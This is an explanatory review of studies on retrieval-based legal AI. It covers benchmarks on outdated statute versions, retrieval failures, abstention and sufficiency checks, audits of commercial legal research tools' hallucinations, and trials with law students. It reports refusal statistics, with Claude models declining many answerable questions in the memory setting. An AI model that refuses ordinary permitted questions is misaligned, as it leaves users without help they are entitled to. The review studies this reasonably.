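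Retrieval systems usually rank sources by how similar their words or meaning are to the query, which can favour an irrelevant source. When asked to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI used a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A model can also misread a relevant passage. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that a court had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in the online game Second Life, but the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

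### Four ways to answer 312 German questions

Prior and colleagues tested five models in four settings. In the memory setting, the models had no sources, while in the web setting they could use search results. The other two settings used date-filtered databases built from six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the income tax act and the code of criminal procedure. In both, a program extracted the date of the facts from the question, the model named the statute, and the system discarded versions not in force on that date. One method then retrieved the six passages closest in meaning to the question, along with the full provisions they came from. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose what to read.

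Of the 312 questions, 115 depended on amendments that took effect after the models' training ended. The table shows the percentage of those 115 questions on which each model earned full marks.

| | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by contents | Filtered, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, outcome | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, version of the law | 14 | 17 | 73 | 75 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, reasoning | 0 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
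| Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | 24 | 63 | 83 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, version of the law | 5 | 56 | 71 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning | 0 | 17 | 50 | 51 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% from memory is not evidence of partial knowledge, because, as Prior and colleagues point out, many questions have only two possible outcomes and guessing would get about half of those right. A model that knew only the old rule and applied it correctly should do much worse than guessing, because the researchers kept only questions on which the old and new versions lead to different results. ChatGPT-5.1 must therefore have reached many right outcomes for the wrong reasons, and it never earned full marks for reasoning.

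With filtered retrieval, both models usually reached the right outcome, but only about half of their answers had fully correct reasoning. Most of the other answers were probably not badly wrong, since scores with retrieval averaged between 0.78 and 0.88 out of 1 on every criterion.

Web search helped Claude much more than it helped ChatGPT. Each model could answer without searching, so ChatGPT may have gained less because it searched less often, as seems to have happened with its answers about Maduro's capture.

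The other 197 questions required applying law that has since changed. Some depended on one provision and others on several. In one of the harder cases, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses 1.2 million euros. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at 1 million euros, while the current cap for such a company is 1.5 million. A model that used the current cap would wrongly award the full loss. These are the percentages of fully correct outcomes.

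| Model and type of question | Memory | Web search | Filtered, by contents | Filtered, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2, one provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 62 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one provision | 35 | 64 | 81 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 79 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one provision | 37 | 40 | 44 | 50 |
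| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 45 | 39 |

Web search did not reliably improve the answers. With it, ChatGPT-5.2 reached the right outcome slightly less often but gave fully correct reasoning more often. DeepSeek gained little, but it has no search tool of its own, so a separate program searched and gave it short extracts.

The age of the case made a significant difference only when models used web search, where they scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on cases dated after October 2014 than on earlier ones. Prior and colleagues think that search engines favour newer pages and so return current statutes even for old cases. Old versions may also be hard to find. Germany has no official machine-readable database of past statutes, and the researchers had to take theirs from a privately run website.

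With filtered retrieval, Claude Opus 4.5 earned full marks for reasoning on 29% to 37% of questions that combine several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 on 18% to 29%, and DeepSeek on 7% to 12%. The researchers' conclusion that models can generally do the legal reasoning once they have the right text is too generous for these questions.

### Refusals, dates and machine-written questions

The memory setting was unfair to models that follow instructions closely. The prompt instructed them to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient, but it included no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of the 115 questions about new amendments, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 about a single older provision, while ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

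These refusals don't explain the benefit of retrieval. With them excluded, Sonnet's share of correct outcomes from memory rises from 24% to 30% and Opus's from 35% to 45%, still far below their results with filtered texts. The instruction could also have made the remaining answers worse, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

ChatGPT-5.2 refused more often when it had texts. It refused 1 of the single-provision questions when answering from memory, but 15 when it chose provisions from the table of contents. The German prompt's instruction allowing refusal made sense in that setting, and some of these refusals may have been correct because a needed provision was missing. When ChatGPT-5.2 answered, it was right 84% of the time, about the same as Opus. The increase in refusals differs from the finding that retrieved Wikipedia passages make models ask fewer questions, perhaps because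 the German prompt explicitly allowed refusal.

The claim that systems should treat dates as a hard constraint has less direct support than the tables suggest. Prior and colleagues report a "substantial drop in accuracy" when they removed the date filter for some questions, but they give no figures, so we don't know how much of the improvement came from the filter and how much from having any statute to read. For M's question, an ordinary search of an up-to-date Civil Code would probably work just as well. The filter should matter most in cases like the auditor's, where the current text gives the wrong answer. In *TALD-Bench*, just adding a reminder about dates greatly improved several models' choice of Chinese law, so a fair comparison would also include unfiltered retrieval with such a reminder.

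Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the questions and model answers. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed them and rejected 385 of the 697, in some cases because the model answer misstated the law. The remaining questions are probably sound, but they are tidier than a real client's. Each includes a date, and the answer is always in one of six statutes. If a client leaves out the date, as the tenant with no heating did, the filter has no date to use.

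Gemini 3 Flash, an LLM judge, marked the answers. A legal expert separately marked 192 of them and agreed closely with the judge on outcomes (a kappa of 0.86), but less on whether an answer cited the right provisions (0.55). The outcome figures are therefore the most reliable in the study.

### Finding the passage and using it

Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025), in *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, distinguished failing to find a passage from failing to use it. They collected US bar exam questions and yes-or-no questions about state housing law. For each question, researchers or law students had marked a passage that supports the answer. Two small models from 2024 answered with no passage, with a retrieved passage, with the marked passage, and with only a discussion of the question that GPT-3.5, an older model, had written. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

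| | No passage | GPT-3.5's discussion | Retrieved passage | Marked passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, GPT-4o mini | 50 | 48 | 50 | 63 |
| Bar exam, Llama 3 8B | 38 | 43 | 42 | 57 |
| Housing law, GPT-4o mini | 48 | 69 | 72 | 78 |
| Housing law, Llama 3 8B | 59 | 70 | 69 | 75 |

Retrieval barely helped GPT-4o mini on the bar exam questions, mainly because the search rarely found the marked passage, ranking it first for only 3% of them. Exam questions describe a situation and seldom use the words of the rule that determines the answer. Even with the marked passage in the prompt, GPT-4o mini got 37% of the bar questions and 22% of the housing questions wrong.

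Because of these reading errors, better search can bring only a limited gain in accuracy:

gain in accuracy ≈ gain in recall × benefit of having the right passage

Recall is the share of questions for which the search finds the right passage. Having the right passage raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the bar exam by about 20 points. If a better search raises recall by 10 points, accuracy rises by about 2 points (0.10 × 20).

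On housing law questions, retrieved passages raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 24 points, and GPT-3.5's discussion raised it by 20 points without any retrieved statute. For Llama, the discussion helped at least as much as the retrieved passage. GPT-3.5 may have learned some of the law in training, or any legal discussion may stop a small model from defaulting to one answer. If the only comparison had been between "no passage" and "retrieved passage", the whole gain would have seemed to come from the statutes.

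Zheng and colleagues improved the search by having GPT-3.5 reason about the legal issue first and adding its reasoning to the search query. With this addition, simple keyword search found the marked passage for a bar question among its first ten results 11% of the time, up from 5%. The added reasoning can also introduce errors. In one question, a woman sues a newspaper for invasion of privacy over true statements about her birth. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-3.5 wrote that truth is a valid defence, but according to the marked passage, it isn't. A model that relied on the added reasoning instead of the passage would get the law wrong.

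### When the right authority is missing

A search can also return nothing that answers the question. A careful assistant would then say so instead of choosing the closest match.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested this with passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case. Each passage was missing the citing court's summary of the holding, which is what the earlier court decided. Models had to choose the missing summary from five candidates or answer that none was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the true holding with a similar one from another case, so "none" was correct.

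He compared six ordinary LLMs with four decision models, a new type that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table gives error rates in percent for some of these models.

| Model | Type | Picks a holding when none is right | Answers "none" when one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | LLM | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5 | 1.8 |
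| GPT-6 Luna | LLM | 67.1 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | LLM | 85.6 | 2.1 |

Demir emphasises that Jev was the most cautious, but a program that always answered "none" would be even more cautious. Jev's rate was only 8 points lower than Gemini's, and it rejected the right holding six times as often. Users can make a decision model more or less cautious by changing the probability at which it answers "none". When Demir compared the models at the same rate of needless rejections, Gemini's 4.2%, Gemini recognised 62% of the missing holdings and the best decision model 58%. The decision models' main advantage is price. On the version of the task without missing holdings, pplx-decider was as accurate as Gemini at about one fifty-fifth of the cost.

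A decision model is cheap enough to run as a check on another model's answers. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items, while unnecessary human reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Per 100 items, the check therefore prevents 9.0 wrong citations and adds 9.7 unnecessary reviews. It is worth using if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as an unnecessary review, which is surely true for court filings.

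The LLMs ran at low reasoning settings, or with no reasoning for GPT-4o mini, so they might do better with more. The test also covers only one kind of absence, in which a replaced holding doesn't fit the passage. An outdated statute may fit the question perfectly, so a model that did well on Demir's test could still wrongly pick the old version of section 574b for M's case.

### Judging whether the passages are enough

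A system could check whether the retrieved text is sufficient before it answers. In the simplest version, from Joren and colleagues, a model reads the question and the passages and labels the passages sufficient or insufficient. In *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025), a small model instead makes five attempts to name the missing information. A program picks the attempt closest in meaning to the others, and GPT-4o looks for that information in the passages. If GPT-4o finds it, the passages count as sufficient.

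The tests used general questions, not legal ones. The new method was more accurate than the simple label on most datasets. On questions about BBC news articles, it was right 79% of the time, against 64% for the simple label. But it did much worse on two other datasets, including FaithEval, where it scored 58% against the simple label's 78%. All the FaithEval passages tested lacked the necessary information, so the new method wrongly accepted 42% of them. GPT-4o was allowed to count reasonable inferences as evidence, which may have made it too lenient. For legal advice, accepting inadequate sources is usually worse than rejecting adequate ones.

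The label counted as correct can be debatable. One question is how much the band Metallica earned from its 2004 tour. According to the passage, the band's earnings that year rose to $43.1 million thanks to the tour. The passage is labeled sufficient in the dataset. The model gave the same label in one attempt but not in another, on the grounds that the figure covers all the band's earnings, not just those from the tour. A lawyer would probably agree with the second attempt.

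A sufficiency check also can't replace a date filter. The old text of section 574b gives a complete but wrong answer to M's question. A model would accept that text if it checked only whether the passage contains an answer and not when the passage was in force.

### Audits of commercial research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In 2023 and 2024 they promoted retrieval as a way to avoid invented answers, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In the spring of 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of the companies' products with 202 preregistered questions, including bar exam questions, questions about overruled cases and disagreements between courts, and questions with false premises.

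The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. This definition covers more than invented cases, but it suits lawyers, who can't rely on a real case that doesn't support the claim. The researchers counted refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and shows the share of hallucinated answers once incomplete ones are excluded. All figures are percentages.

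| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at the same overall rate, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, often gave no usable answer. Nearly half of the sourced answers it did give were hallucinated. Westlaw's answers were the longest, at about 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to include an error.

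Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool had fetched to work out the likely causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. A better search engine would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. An authority that didn't apply, because it came from the wrong court or place or was no longer valid, contributed to 23% to 38%, depending on the tool. (An answer can have several causes.)

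A lawyer would notice some of the mistakes, such as the Westlaw tool's claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a matter of federal law, which is impossible. Other mistakes would be harder to catch, because the tool repeated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. The researchers suspect that the software removes citations to cases marked as bad law after the model has written its answer. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removes the citations they would need to spot the error.

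All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without retrieval. That comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". They also chose hard questions and don't claim that 17% to 33% is the error rate in everyday use. A second marker agreed with the original marks on 85% of a sample, so small differences between tools mean little.

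These results are for products from 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. Newer evidence is less systematic. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that experienced defenders in New Jersey put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of its answers. Incomplete and wordy answers counted as problems too, so this figure isn't comparable with the 17% to 33%. It still shows that a small, relevant collection of documents doesn't guarantee good answers.

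Demir cites a public tracker that had recorded 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. A tool that only checks whether a case exists would miss these errors. The tracker can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings were prepared with AI and contained no hallucinations.

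### Trials with law students and reviewers

An audit grades a tool's output, but a lawyer can correct that output before using it. Randomised trials measure the work people produce with the tool. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) reported the first such trial of legal analysis in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave GPT-4 to some law students and no AI to others. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

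*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a later trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, tested the retrieval tool Vincent AI with law students, who completed six tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. For each task, the trial randomly assigned each student to use Vincent AI, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview or no AI, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024). LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that the preprint covered 127 students. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from Clio, the company that sells Vincent, gives 137 for the published version.

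Vincent and o1-preview both improved the quality of work on four of six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five tasks. It also reports that work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

The two results can both be true, although this one sounds much better than the audit's. The audit counted errors in the tools' answers, while the trial counted errors in the students' finished work, and students may have removed some of the tool's mistakes. The studies also used different products and tasks. The trial doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent and o1-preview also differ in their underlying models and software. A cleaner test would give students the same model with and without access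 to legal sources.

How a tool presents its sources can affect how quickly people review them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students read legal complaints. Highlighting the relevant passages cut the time they needed by 30% with no measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone neither saved time nor improved quality. A careful reader still has to check a summary against the whole document, whereas a highlight takes the reader to the original words.

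The researchers who cite that experiment built a tool with highlights and citations for reviewing default judgments, which courts issue against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. In their randomised trial on debt-collection cases, the tool made reviewers faster and more accurate. They suggest their study may be the first to show meaningful gains in both speed and accuracy on a legal task, although *AI-Powered Lawyering* had already reported gains in speed and quality. Reviewing a debt-collection file is a narrower task than legal research, because the reviewer already has the relevant documents.

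Checking a source takes legal skill, and relying on AI could weaken that skill. Four Minnesota law professors tested this with about 100 students in another 2026 trial, described by Midwest Frontier AI. Students who had used AI early in their work did better later, even after losing access to it, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the American Arbitration Association's interview with Schwarcz. The interview also covers risks when students use AI to revise legal analysis. After finding the words "text form" in section 574b, M's lawyer still needs to check the date from which they apply, a small step that is easy to forget.
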